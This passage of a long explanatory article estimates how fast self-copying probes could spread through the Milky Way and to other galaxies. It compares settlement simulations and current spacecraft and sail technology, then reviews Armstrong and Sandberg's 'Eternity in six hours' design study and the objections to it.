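Wiley calls the assumptions of the percolation model unnatural, and two of them do look doubtful for machines. Landis gives each colony a fresh, independent chance of losing interest. Probes that carry identical instructions would tend to make the same choice, so most would continue or most would stop. This would remove the scattered gaps, but a fault that appears after 300 generations could halt the expansion everywhere. Machines intelligent enough to rewrite their own goals might come to differ from one another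 as human colonies do, and Landis's model would then fit them better.

The other doubtful assumption is that a colony permanently blocks the way once it stops spreading. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that such models keep the stars fixed. Real stars move, so active settlements eventually drift past an empty region. A working probe could also restart a dead factory, or fly past it to the next star.

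Machines that need only raw material should leave few gaps for lack of habitable planets, but they still need enough range to cross regions where stars are sparse. In Bjørk's model, the density of stars falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10,000 light-years from the centre. If that holds out to 50,000 light-years, near the edge of the disc, machines able to use every star would need a range of about 16 light-years to keep the network connected, which is a flight of 160 years at 0.1c. The empty outer regions in the 2021 simulation therefore reflect its 10-light-year limit on ship range, and probes with a modestly longer range could fill them.

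Settlements can also die after they have done some expanding. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that the galaxy then settles into a balance between deaths and new foundings:

share of usable systems occupied = 1 − (time between launches / lifetime of a settlement)

If a settlement lasts twice as long as the gap between its launches, half the usable systems are occupied at any time. If it dies before its first launch, the share falls to zero. In the team's 117 simulations, some expansions survived even though the formula predicted they would die out. By chance, a few usable systems lay close together, and whenever a settlement in one died out, its neighbours resettled the system. Large empty regions surrounded these clusters. In one run with a few such clusters, each containing tens of systems, a given system had an 89 percent chance of going a million years without a settlement.

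When factories have plenty of stars in range, the share of systems occupied settles close to 100 percent. If each factory launches a probe every 500 years, as in Freitas's design, and works for 50,000 years, a version of the formula that allows for 1,000-year flights gives 97 percent of systems occupied. The other 3 percent would be systems that machines had already reached but that were temporarily empty.

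### Which inputs make the difference

The times in the table describe different achievements, so the last column matters as much as the one before it.

| Simulation | Probe speed | Copying | Pause | Time | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjørk, 8 large probes | 0.1c | no | none, flybys | 292 million years | 4% of the habitable ring |
| Bjørk, 200 large probes | 0.1c | no | none, flybys | 15 million years | 4% of the habitable ring |
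| Cotta and Morales, 8 large probes | 0.1c | no | none, flybys | 3.1 billion years | 25% of the habitable ring |
| Cotta and Morales, 64 large probes | 0.1c | no | none, flybys | 68 million years | 25% of the habitable ring |
| Nicholson and Forgan, engines only | 0.00003c | yes | none | 5–10 million years | 200,000 stars |
| Nicholson and Forgan, slingshots | up to 0.01c | yes | none | 1 million years | 200,000 stars |
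| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, worked case with every star usable | 0.01c | yes | 100 years, plus waits for stars | 28 million years | front crosses the galaxy |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, few usable stars | hardly matters | yes | waits for passing stars | 300 million years | front crosses the galaxy |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2021 | 0.00003c | yes | at least 100,000 years | 1 billion years | inner galaxy |

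Exploration time depends most on whether probes can copy themselves. In Nicholson and Forgan's simulations, copying cut that time about a thousandfold with the same engines and stars. A fixed fleet can be comparably fast only if someone builds tens of thousands of probes in the home system.

Among the cases where probes copy themselves and the stars move, differences in speed and range explain most of the gap between 28 million and a billion years. The ships in the 2021 simulation are 300 times slower than those in the worked case, and their range is barely enough to reach the next star. Star motion greatly helps these slow ships spread but makes almost no difference to fast ones. In the 4 million years of Tipler's fast estimate, a star drifting at 30 kilometres a second moves about 400 light-years relative to its neighbours, less than half a percent of the galaxy's width.

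Construction time matters less than either. If settlements in the worked case took 1,000 years instead of 100 to build a probe, the crossing would take about 39 million years instead of 28 million. All the copying simulations also assume that every probe arrives and works. If nine out of ten failed, a settlement launching one every 100 years would succeed about once every 1,000 years, and the crossing would again take about 39 million years, provided that settlements last long enough to keep launching.

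## Hardware built so far: spacecraft speeds and self-copying machines

The slowest probes in those simulations travel at about 10 kilometres a second, and spacecraft already go faster. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, or 0.000057c. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (Heller and Hippke, 2017) estimates that a spacecraft at that speed would take about 75,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. Crossing the galaxy would take 1.8 billion years.

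The fastest spacecraft so far is NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which passed the Sun in December 2024 at 430,000 miles an hour (192 kilometres a second, or 0.00064c). Crossing the galaxy at that speed would take about 160 million years. But Parker gained its speed by falling towards the Sun, and it slows down again on the way out. Escaping the Sun from Parker's closest point takes about 197 kilometres a second, so the probe stays in orbit and slows to about 12 kilometres a second at the far end. It also needed seven flybys of Venus to lose enough orbital energy to get so close to the Sun, whereas a departing starship would need to gain orbital energy.

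A rocket can still make use of the fall, as Tipler's 1980 design did. The speed left over after escaping is

leftover speed = √(v² − escape speed²)

where v is the speed at the closest point. If Parker had carried an engine able to add 10 kilometres a second there, it would have reached 202 and left the solar system with about 45 to spare. That is a good return on a small engine, but it is only 0.00015c.

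Chemical rockets cannot reach a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) by burning more fuel. Their exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, and every 4.5 kilometres a second of extra speed multiplies the starting mass by 2.7. Lin, de Sterke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Photonic lightsails* that accelerating a single proton to 0.1c this way would take more propellant than the mass of the observable universe. No fusion engine has flown, but fusion exhaust would be much faster, and the aerospace engineer Long considers speeds of 0.05c to 0.15c plausible for such engines.

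### Light sails and Breakthrough Starshot

A light sail leaves its engine and its energy supply at home. A laser shines on a thin mirror, and the reflected light pushes the mirror away with a force of

force = 2P / c

where P is the laser power that reaches the sail. The push is tiny for the power involved. A beam of 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 large power stations, gives roughly 670 newtons, which is the weight of an adult on Earth. But if the whole craft weighs two grams, that force accelerates it at more than 30,000 times Earth's gravity.

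Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, was a plan to send chip-sized probes past Alpha Centauri at 0.2c (20% of the speed of light). A mothership would release sails four or five metres wide, each carrying one probe. On the ground, 100 million small lasers would combine into a single 100-gigawatt beam and accelerate each sail to 0.2c in about ten minutes. Each probe would fly past Alpha Centauri about 20 years later and send back about 100 kilobytes of data.

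The laser is the hardest part, because all the beams must stay in phase despite turbulence in the air above them. James Benford, a physicist who led Starshot's sail team for several years, estimates in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) that the array is about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. Lin and colleagues report a cost of nearly a trillion dollars at today's prices. They add that the price of suitable laser power has halved every four years, which would reduce the cost to billions within 30 years if the trend continued.

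Parts of the Starshot plan were tested separately. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, researchers combined tens of lasers in the laboratory and assembled millimetre-scale pieces of sail. In 2019 the engineer Zachary Manchester, whose work Starshot supported in a small way, released 105 tiny satellites into Earth orbit and showed that they could communicate with one another. Earlier experiments showed that a carbon cone five centimetres wide can stay centred on a microwave beam. Nobody has flown a sail on a laser beam over any useful distance.

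Starshot's director told Scientific American that the programme was "on hold". Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects to the magazine's bleak account. He says that the project paused in 2024 to restructure and find wider support, and that its first phase succeeded because it was only meant to look for fatal obstacles and found none. But he agrees that the solutions exist only as concepts and need experiments. The accounts also differ on spending. Milner pledged $100 million, while one participant estimates that the project spent about $4.5 million on contracts and Benford puts the total at $25 million.

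Sail research has continued without Starshot. In 2025 a Dutch and American team made a silicon nitride sail six centimetres square and 0.2 micrometres thick (*Interstellar Sailing Might Not Break the Bank*, Optics and Photonics News). The most demanding test of such a material came from Delft, where Norder, Keşkekler and Norte hung a mirror two millimetres wide on thin tethers and shone a 210-watt laser at it (*High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*, 2026). The light pushed the mirror 1.75 micrometres in about a twentieth of a millisecond, roughly 10,000 times as far as in earlier experiments on such thin reflectors.

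Within milliseconds, though, heat was bending the mirror more than the light was pushing it. In computer models, the mirror buckles when its centre is only about 8°C warmer than its edge. The buckling should be worse in space, because the experiment reached only about 3 percent of the intensity that Starshot would need, lasted seconds instead of minutes, and took place in air, which helped to cool the mirror. Norder and colleagues treat the buckling as a design problem, perhaps solvable by varying the pattern of holes across the sail, but they have not yet solved it.

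They also calculate that a 48-megawatt laser could push a 45-centimetre sail of the same material, carrying a one-gram payload, to about 90 kilometres a second (0.0003c) in five minutes. Tipler expected the same speed from a 1980 rocket. The laser would need 160 times the power of the 300-kilowatt systems that engineers have demonstrated. Berthet, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2024), in *Space sails for achieving major space exploration goals*, found no test of a laser-driven sail in orbit. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) still placed the technology at the stage of concepts and early experiments.

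### Stopping at the other end

At 0.2c, a probe would cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon in about six seconds. A probe can take pictures during a quick flyby, but one that has to mine an asteroid must stop, and there is no laser at the destination to slow it down.

A rocket can brake with its own engine, but it must first accelerate the fuel it will use for braking. A ship that needs 100 tonnes at launch for every tonne it brings up to speed needs about 10,000 tonnes for every tonne it also brings to rest. The Daedalus starship, designed only to fly past its target, weighed about 120 tonnes per tonne of payload, while Freitas's version, which stops, weighs 10,000 tonnes per tonne.

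Robert Forward suggested in 1984 that part of a large laser-driven sail could detach and reflect the laser light back onto the rest, slowing it. But according to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017), keeping the beam focused over interstellar distances would take optics thousands of kilometres across.

Most other designs brake against something already there, either the thin gas between the stars or the light of the target star. A magnetic sail uses the gas. It is a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field turns back the protons the craft runs into, and each one slows the craft a little. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated the paths of the protons and found that the loop stops them as well as a solid wall of area

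A = 0.081 × πR² × [ln(I / (1,550,000 × β))]³

where R is the radius of the loop, I the current in amperes and β the speed as a fraction of c. Fast protons need a strong field to turn them. At 0.1c a loop carrying less than 155,000 amperes stops almost none, and even at the best current, 420,000 amperes, it starts out working like a wall only 8 percent of its own area.

Stopping from 0.1c at Proxima Centauri would take a loop 1,600 kilometres in radius and a craft of 1,500 tonnes. Gros calculates that a craft travelling at a three-hundredth of the speed of light could weigh just 1.5 tonnes and still stop, even in a region where the gas is much thinner, but its trip to the star Trappist-1, 39.5 light-years away, would take 12,000 years.

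*Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (Perakis and Hein, 2016) gives a more optimistic estimate. It adds an electric sail, a set of long charged wires that pushes protons away and works better at low speed. With both sails, a craft of about eight tonnes slows from 0.05c in 29 years, compared with 40 years using the magnetic sail alone. Gros's formula implies that a craft would need a mass of more than 200 tonnes to do this with only a magnetic sail. The two calculations treat the gas differently, with Gros following each proton separately, and only a measurement can show which is more accurate.

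No one has made such a measurement of a magnetic sail in flight, and Berthet and colleagues found no orbital test of one. Electric sails are slightly further along. The first satellite meant to test one, ESTCube-1, never unreeled its wire, and two later attempts failed because of communication and launch problems. Aalto University's *Finland's Foresail-1p science satellite successfully launched into space* describes the next attempt, which is to measure the drag on a charged wire in Earth orbit. In 2025, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported a laboratory measurement of the force on a small electric sail. All of these tests concern speeds of kilometres a second rather than thousands of kilometres a second.

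Braking by starlight needs no current, but the sail must be extremely light. Heller and Hippke calculate that a sail 316 metres wide, nearly as light per square metre as a single layer of carbon atoms, could stop a 10-gram payload arriving at 0.046c. It would have to pass within five stellar radii of Alpha Centauri A, which is brighter than the Sun. At Proxima Centauri, a dim red dwarf, the same sail could stop only if it arrived at 0.004c or slower. Most of the galaxy's stars are red dwarfs, so probes that relied on starlight to brake would have to travel slowly or skip most stars.

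*Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) doubts that fast probes could brake by any method, but considers slow probes of about a tonne feasible. They would also be easier to launch, because the laser powering their solar cells would need only around 100 megawatts, a thousandth of the power of Starshot's. Flying across the galaxy at a three-hundredth of the speed of light would take them 30 million years, three times as long as Barlow's probes.

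### Machines that copy themselves

The most detailed early plan for a self-copying factory came from a NASA summer study in 1980. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land on the Moon, where its robots would mine the soil, refine it and build a second factory within a year. The study's engineers thought the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its parts by mass. Earth would supply the rest, including computer chips and precision bearings.

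Freitas, who worked on that study, allowed 500 years per copy for his starship, mainly because its factory has to build and fuel a ship of 10 million tonnes, while the lunar factory only has to build another 100-tonne factory.

Importing a few percent of a factory's parts is practical on the Moon but not across a galaxy. At 4 percent, each new 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes from home, so 100 billion factories would need 400 billion tonnes. Even one kilogram of chips per factory would add up to 100 million tonnes, all of which the probes would have to carry. To keep growing, a self-copying fleet must make all its own parts, including those that are hardest to manufacture.

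In 2020, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein designed a small, partly self-copying probe based on current and near-term technology. It would make most of the mass of each copy, but would carry the microchips and other complex electronics from Earth rather than make them. The probe could multiply until the chips ran out, and might be useful for exploring the solar system.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would build self-copying machines without computer chips. Ellery argues that a machine able to make motors and electronics can make almost any other machine, since robots, drills and 3D printers all consist largely of motors and the circuits that control them. Ellery's group has printed parts of electric motors and proposes using vacuum tubes for the circuits, because they need metal and glass instead of ultra-pure silicon and the huge factories that pattern it.

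Vacuum tubes could control a drill but not run a powerful AI. A leading AI chip of 2022 contained 80 billion transistors. Replacing each one with a one-gram tube would take 80,000 tonnes of tubes, and they would be far slower. If the probes need anything like human-level AI, someone has to work out how to make chips from asteroid rock. Barlow thinks the probes could manage with much simpler minds.

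*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes self-copying as a near-term technology that may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which it expects to be practical within half a century. The paper even argues that a probe could build a simple nuclear reactor from lunar material. The individual steps are plausible, but nobody has combined them. No one has yet made a motor, bearing, solar cell or computer chip in space from lunar or asteroid ore. The closest thing to have flown is a NASA instrument on Mars that made about 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023. Even on Earth, no machine has turned ore into a complete copy of itself.

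### Copying errors and wear

Once such a machine exists, it has to copy its plans accurately for a very long time. If the plans fill a trillion bits and copying gets one bit in 10 billion wrong, each new probe picks up about 100 errors. After the 1,000 generations of Barlow's scheme, a probe would carry about 100,000 errors.

Error-correcting codes deal with this by storing the same information more than once. The simplest kind keeps three sets of the plans and takes a majority vote on every bit before copying. A wrong bit gets through only if two of the three sets are wrong in the same place, which at these rates happens in about one probe in 30 million. Among 100 billion probes, about 3,000 would still start with a new error. With five sets, the chance of a single such error in the whole fleet is about one in a million. The plans are small enough that the extra sets take up almost no room.

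The calculation assumes that errors strike each set independently, but a faulty reading device could damage all five in the same way. More seriously, the code protects the plans but not the parts. A worn lathe can cut a bad shaft from perfect plans, and if that shaft goes into the next factory's lathe, the fault may grow from one generation to the next. A factory would need to check its parts against a standard that does not drift, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. Engineers do this routinely on Earth, but people there can step in when the inspection equipment fails.

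Wear during the flight is harder to test. The Voyagers have worked for more than 45 years, about as long as a flight to the nearest star would take at 0.1c. Slower probes are easier to stop, but they have to last much longer. At a three-hundredth of the speed of light, the same flight takes nearly 1,300 years. Barlow's 100-light-year hops take 10,000 years. A probe can refresh its stored plans, but only while its power supply and circuits still work. Gros mentions research on self-repairing electronics built from silicon nanowires. Dust could also damage the coils of a magnetic sail during the long braking phase, according to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes*.

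### The distance still to go

The last column of the table gives flying time only, over 100,000 light-years.

| Craft | Speed | Status in 2026 | Can it stop? | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 0.000057c | flying | no | 1.8 billion years |
| Parker Solar Probe, at its fastest | 0.00064c | flying, bound to the Sun | no | cannot leave |
| Norder and colleagues' 45-centimetre sail | 0.0003c | calculation | no | about 330 million years |
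| Gros's slow magnetic sail | 0.0033c | calculation | yes, on paper | 30 million years |
| Heller and Hippke's starlight sail | 0.046c | calculation | yes, at bright stars | 2.2 million years |
| Starshot | 0.2c | on hold | no | 500,000 years |

Barlow's 0.01c is about 175 times Voyager 1's speed, and Hart's 0.1c is about 1,750 times. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram would need about 30,000 times as much energy at Barlow's speed and about 3 million times as much at Hart's.

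The gap is wider once weight is counted, because Starshot's craft weighs a few grams and Freitas's seed weighs 443 tonnes. Under Benford's rule for minimizing the cost of a laser-driven mission, speed is inversely proportional to the fourth root of mass. The rule was meant for small probes, far lighter than the seed, but if it still held, the seed would travel at about 0.0014c and have a flying time of 70 million years. A much lighter factory would travel faster, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg assume one of only 30 grams, but nobody knows how to build it.

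No existing spacecraft can stop at another star or build a copy of itself, so none provides a basis for estimating how long it would take to cross the galaxy. Probes still lack both a way to build copies and a better engine, but the copying matters more, because self-copying probes could cross the galaxy well within its age even at Voyager 1's speed.

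## A design study for reaching every galaxy within range

Existing hardware gives no basis for an estimate, but we can instead ask what a far more capable industry could build within known physics. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked this about reaching every galaxy that a probe leaving now could ever reach. They concluded that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to launch probes to all of them.

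Their argument was also about aliens. If travel between galaxies is easy, aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached us too, and their absence also needs explaining. In Oxford University's press release, *Silence in the sky* (2013), Sandberg says this makes the puzzle tougher "by a factor of billions". Others have used the study to think about the far future. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) starts from the premise that such probes are feasible and discusses what they would do once they arrive.

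The study uses exploratory engineering, which means looking for machines that nobody can build yet but that break no known law of physics. This method can show that something is possible, but not when anyone will do it. To keep the designs plausible for future engineers, Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, including self-copying and intelligence, since bacteria and brains exist, and that machines can take over any task a person can do. The size of a project is then no obstacle by itself, because machines can keep building machines until there are enough. They expect these abilities within "the next few millennia", so their study does not estimate the preparation time.

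### The replicator and its brakes

The replicator is the part that has to arrive and start copying itself, while the probe is everything that leaves the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's design, as an upper bound for the replicator's mass, and then assume 30 grams. They reason from the smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and can each grow into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. The other 29 grams allow for an AI, plus arms and tools to extract minerals from an asteroid. Instructions would add little weight, since all of humanity's data, as estimated in 2011, would fit into three grams at the density of DNA.

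A fixed installation launches the probe, so the probe carries fuel only for stopping. Magnetic sails might stop it more cheaply, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave them out to keep the design conservative. For a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives

launch mass / final mass = exp[artanh(v/c) × c/w]

where v is the speed to lose and w is the speed of the exhaust. The function artanh is close to v/c at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light. The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy:

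w = c × √(2η − η²)

Nuclear fission turns less than a thousandth of its fuel into energy, which gives an exhaust speed of about 0.04c. Fusion gives 0.084c, and a matter-antimatter reaction gives 0.57c. These figures include a 5 percent deduction for the weight of engines and tanks.

For a fission engine stopping from 0.5c, the bracket is 0.549 / 0.0397, or 13.8, which gives a mass ratio of about a million. A 30-gram replicator then needs a 31-tonne probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35 tonnes. Stopping from 0.99c with the same engine would take a probe heavier than Jupiter. They therefore choose a practical speed for each engine: 0.5c for fission, 0.8c for fusion with a 15-tonne probe, and 0.99c for antimatter with a 5-kilogram probe. A fourth version weighs one kilogram, leaves at 0.99c and can barely slow itself down. It suits only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion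 of space would remove most of its speed before it arrived.

### Dust and the number of probes

At 0.99c, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can repair the damage from anything smaller and that anything larger destroys it. To expect one survivor, the launcher has to send

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

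probes, where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. They set A at one square centimetre, for a probe folded up as tightly as possible while it coasts. For ρ, they estimate one dangerous grain in a cube of intergalactic space about 15,000 kilometres wide, slightly wider than the Earth.

On the longest trip, some 13 billion light-years, a probe would hit between three and four such grains on average. Its chance of missing them all is about one in 31, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 probes to each galaxy. For the farthest galaxies, there is still roughly a one in four chance that all 40 are lost, and reducing that to one in 100 would take about 140 probes. Most targets are much nearer, though, and the expansion of space gradually slows a probe relative to the dust around it. Slower probes can survive heavier grains,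 so two per galaxy are enough at 0.5c and 0.8c.

A cross-section of one square centimetre is hard to accept for the heavier probes, because a 35-tonne rod of uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A compact craft would have a front thousands of times larger and hit proportionally more dust grains, but its fuel could double as a shield. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that the difficulty of braking usually limits heavy probes before dust does.

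### Taking Mercury apart

The launcher's power comes from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

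Lifting all that rock takes a great deal of energy, which the first collectors would supply. The calculation makes five assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes usable power at Mercury.
- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning rock into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.
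- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

At Mercury's distance, one square kilometre of collectors would provide about 3 gigawatts. Using a tenth of that power to lift material, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, would raise about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Each five-year round therefore multiplies the swarm several hundredfold, and six rounds would expand one square kilometre to a full sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass lifted in the last four years.

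With growth this fast, the exact figures matter little. If each round multiplied the swarm only tenfold, the job would take about 83 years. But the machines must build all the mining equipment and factories as well as the collectors, or growth will stop once the imported equipment is fully in use. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) says the main assumption is that the machines can do this. He guesses that the whole world working together could set up the first square kilometre in about 15 years.

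### Six hours of sunlight

A 15-tonne fusion probe at 0.8c carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, and together they need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the swarm turns a third into electricity and the launcher turns half of that into motion:

1.37 × 10³⁰ J / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 1/3 × 1/2) = about 21,600 seconds, or six hours

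The table gives all four versions. Distances are today's values and exclude later expansion. The galaxy counts include only bright galaxies. Probes launched at higher speeds can reach farther because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away during the flight.

| Braking engine | Launch speed | Launch mass | Farthest reach, light-years | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Launch power needed, 30-gram replicator | Launch power needed, 500-tonne replicator |
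|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Six hours is how long the Sun takes to emit the energy needed to launch the fusion fleet. A probe travelling at 0.8c would take about 3 million years to reach Andromeda and many billions of years to reach the most distant target galaxies. Launching 1.52 billion probes in six hours would also be unrealistic, because it would mean launching 70,000 a second. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the project would need only a small share of a civilization's resources. With a millionth of the Sun's output, a civilization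 could launch the fusion fleet in about 700 years.

Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 0.99c takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about eight hours of the world's present energy use, if the launcher wastes nothing. The study's table lists an energy ten times too high, but its total for the fleet agrees with the lower number. The 15-tonne fusion probe needs a year and a half of the world's energy use. A single intergalactic probe would be an enormous project for today's economy, and sending a billion would be a small project only for an industry that already captures much of a star's output.

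### Direct launch instead of short hops

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes at every target at once instead of sending them from star to star. Coasting takes no fuel, so a distant galaxy takes hardly more resources to reach than a near one, apart from the extra probes needed in case some hit dust. When a replicator arrives, it builds its own swarm and launches probes at nearly every star in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of copying are enough to cover everything within reach.

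Direct launch also changes the calculation for the Milky Way. Each probe makes only one hop, so there is no construction time at intermediate stops, which dominated several of the earlier estimates. The total is the time to build one swarm at home plus the flight time. At 0.1c, a flight across the full width of the galaxy takes a million years, compared with 6 million in the worked example with 10-light-year hops and 500-year pauses.

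Spreading across this galaxy would take modest energy even with heavy replicators, because stopping from 0.1c is much easier than stopping from higher speeds. With the study's fusion engine, a 500-tonne replicator needs a probe of about 1,600 tonnes. Sending one to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take roughly five weeks of the full swarm's power. Filling this galaxy therefore doesn't require the 30-gram replicator, the assumption that readers find hardest to believe.

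With fewer generations, fewer copying errors also build up. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) proposes that builders would design their probes to last only as many generations as they need, rather than try to prevent such errors indefinitely. In its model, the expansion slows and finally stops, leaving each civilization inside a small sphere of its own probes. That is a serious objection to a scheme of many short hops like Barlow's, but not to one that needs only three generations.

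A few stops can still be worthwhile on very long trips. The expansion of the universe steadily reduces a probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it, and stopping to launch again restores that speed. In calculations that Sandberg reports, a probe launched at 0.5c gets 86 percent farther if it stops and relaunches every billion years, which increases the volume within reach more than sixfold. At 0.8c, it gets 60 percent farther.

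A group that gathers energy first can also arrive before one that leaves at once. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. One has most of the solar system's resources, leaves immediately at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c at first, but it collects energy from nearby stars, then travels faster and arrives after 214 years. This second group loses if it gathers energy for less than 7 years or more than 40.

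### Problems that mostly raise the cost

Armstrong and Sandberg say their most vulnerable assumptions are rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. They are least comfortable with fission, where they assume "somewhat arbitrarily" that the probe uses 90 percent of the energy in its fuel. Present reactor designs could reach a little over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the rocket equation gives a probe of 3,400 tonnes instead of 31, and launching the fission fleet takes a little over two days instead of half an hour.

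A more basic objection is that fission mostly produces heat, while a rocket needs its exhaust to fly out in one direction. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* recounts that the programmer Oliver Habryka raised this objection and then found a possible answer in the fission-fragment rocket, which uses the pieces of the split atoms as exhaust. Nobody has built one, but its designers expect exhaust speeds of 3 to 5 percent of the speed of light. The probe would weigh about 1.8 tonnes at 5 percent and 2,700 tonnes at 3 percent. Halving the study's assumed exhaust speed to 2 percent would raise the fuel requirement a millionfold.

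Even then, the fleet would need less than 60 years of the swarm's launch power, but Mercury would not have enough uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the planet contains about 3 trillion tonnes, and this fleet would need over 2,000 times as much. The 938-year option in the table, which uses fission probes with 500-tonne replicators, is infeasible for the same reason, because it would take tens of thousands of times Mercury's supply.

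Fission fuel also decays, which the study does not allow for. Uranium-235 loses half its atoms every 700 million years. More than half of the 116 million galaxies on the fission list are over 3 billion light-years away, so a probe at 0.5c would fly for at least 6 billion years and arrive with less than 1 percent of its fuel. It might instead carry thorium, which decays much more slowly, and breed fuel from it before braking. Fusion is the safer of the two nuclear engines to base the argument on. Half of any tritium decays in 12 years, but it turns into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, though at a higher temperature.

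Fusion is also sensitive to efficiency, as Sandberg acknowledges in an interview, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He says it makes no practical difference whether the launches take 15 years or six hours, but losses matter much more with heavy replicators. With 500-tonne replicators and a reactor 45 percent less efficient, he estimates that the launches would take a billion years. The rocket equation gives about half a billion years if the exhaust is 45 percent slower, but only about a million if the reactor releases 45 percent less energy.

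The smallest probes weigh only 30 grams in total by the end of braking, so the reactor that burns the last of their fuel must weigh even less. Armstrong later described a way around this problem, which he credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. The probe releases the replicator on a small sail, and a laser on the rest of the craft slows the replicator down. The heavy machinery never stops, so it needs no fuel for braking. With a perfect mirror and laser, stopping the replicator from 0.8c takes as much light energy as is contained in its entire mass. Fusion could supply that energy from about 270 times the replicator's mass in fuel, whereas the rocket needs more than 450,000 times. This would be a large improvement even if the laser wasted 90 percent of its power, although nobody has worked out how small the laser and reactor could be.

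The study also gives few details of the launcher. It mentions coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a row of magnetic coils, as well as lasers and particle beams. At an acceleration of a million times Earth's gravity, reaching 0.8c takes about 40 seconds and a track 6 million kilometres long, some 16 times the distance to the Moon. Launching 70,000 probes a second would put nearly 3 million on the tracks at any moment. By 2014 Sandberg thought such launchers "feasible but cumbersome" and preferred lasers, with lines of thin free-floating lenses to keep the beam narrow. Spreading the launches over 1,000 years would cut the rate to one probe every 20 seconds, and the delay would be trivial compared with a flight of millions of years.

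The 31 years for Mercury are probably too short. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the study's plan would beam a large share of the Sun's power to a small planet, where much of it would turn to heat. If all of the Sun's power heated Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. If half the power lifts rock and half becomes heat, keeping the surface at 2,000 kelvin, near the rock's melting point, would stretch the job to about 840 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power lifts material, in which case the delay could be several times longer.

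That is a good objection to the schedule, but a much smaller swarm would be enough. One percent of the swarm needs one percent of the rock, which would take about 14 years to lift at 2,000 kelvin with the same half-and-half split. That smaller swarm would then launch the fusion fleet in 25 days. Thinner mirrors would also reduce the material needed. With a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which the study describes as likely, mirrors could surround the Sun using about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt, not counting supports. Armstrong has since said that a real project would probably use large asteroids instead of Mercury.

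### Problems that would change the travel time

More energy does not solve the problem of dust inside the galaxy. Between galaxies, a probe at 0.99c would hit one dangerous grain every 3.9 billion light-years or so, on average. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that dust can be a few million times denser inside galaxies, which cuts that distance to about 3,300 light-years. A probe crossing the whole galaxy in one flight would then hit about 30 dangerous grains on average, so the launcher would have to send some 20 trillion probes to every target on the far side for one to survive.

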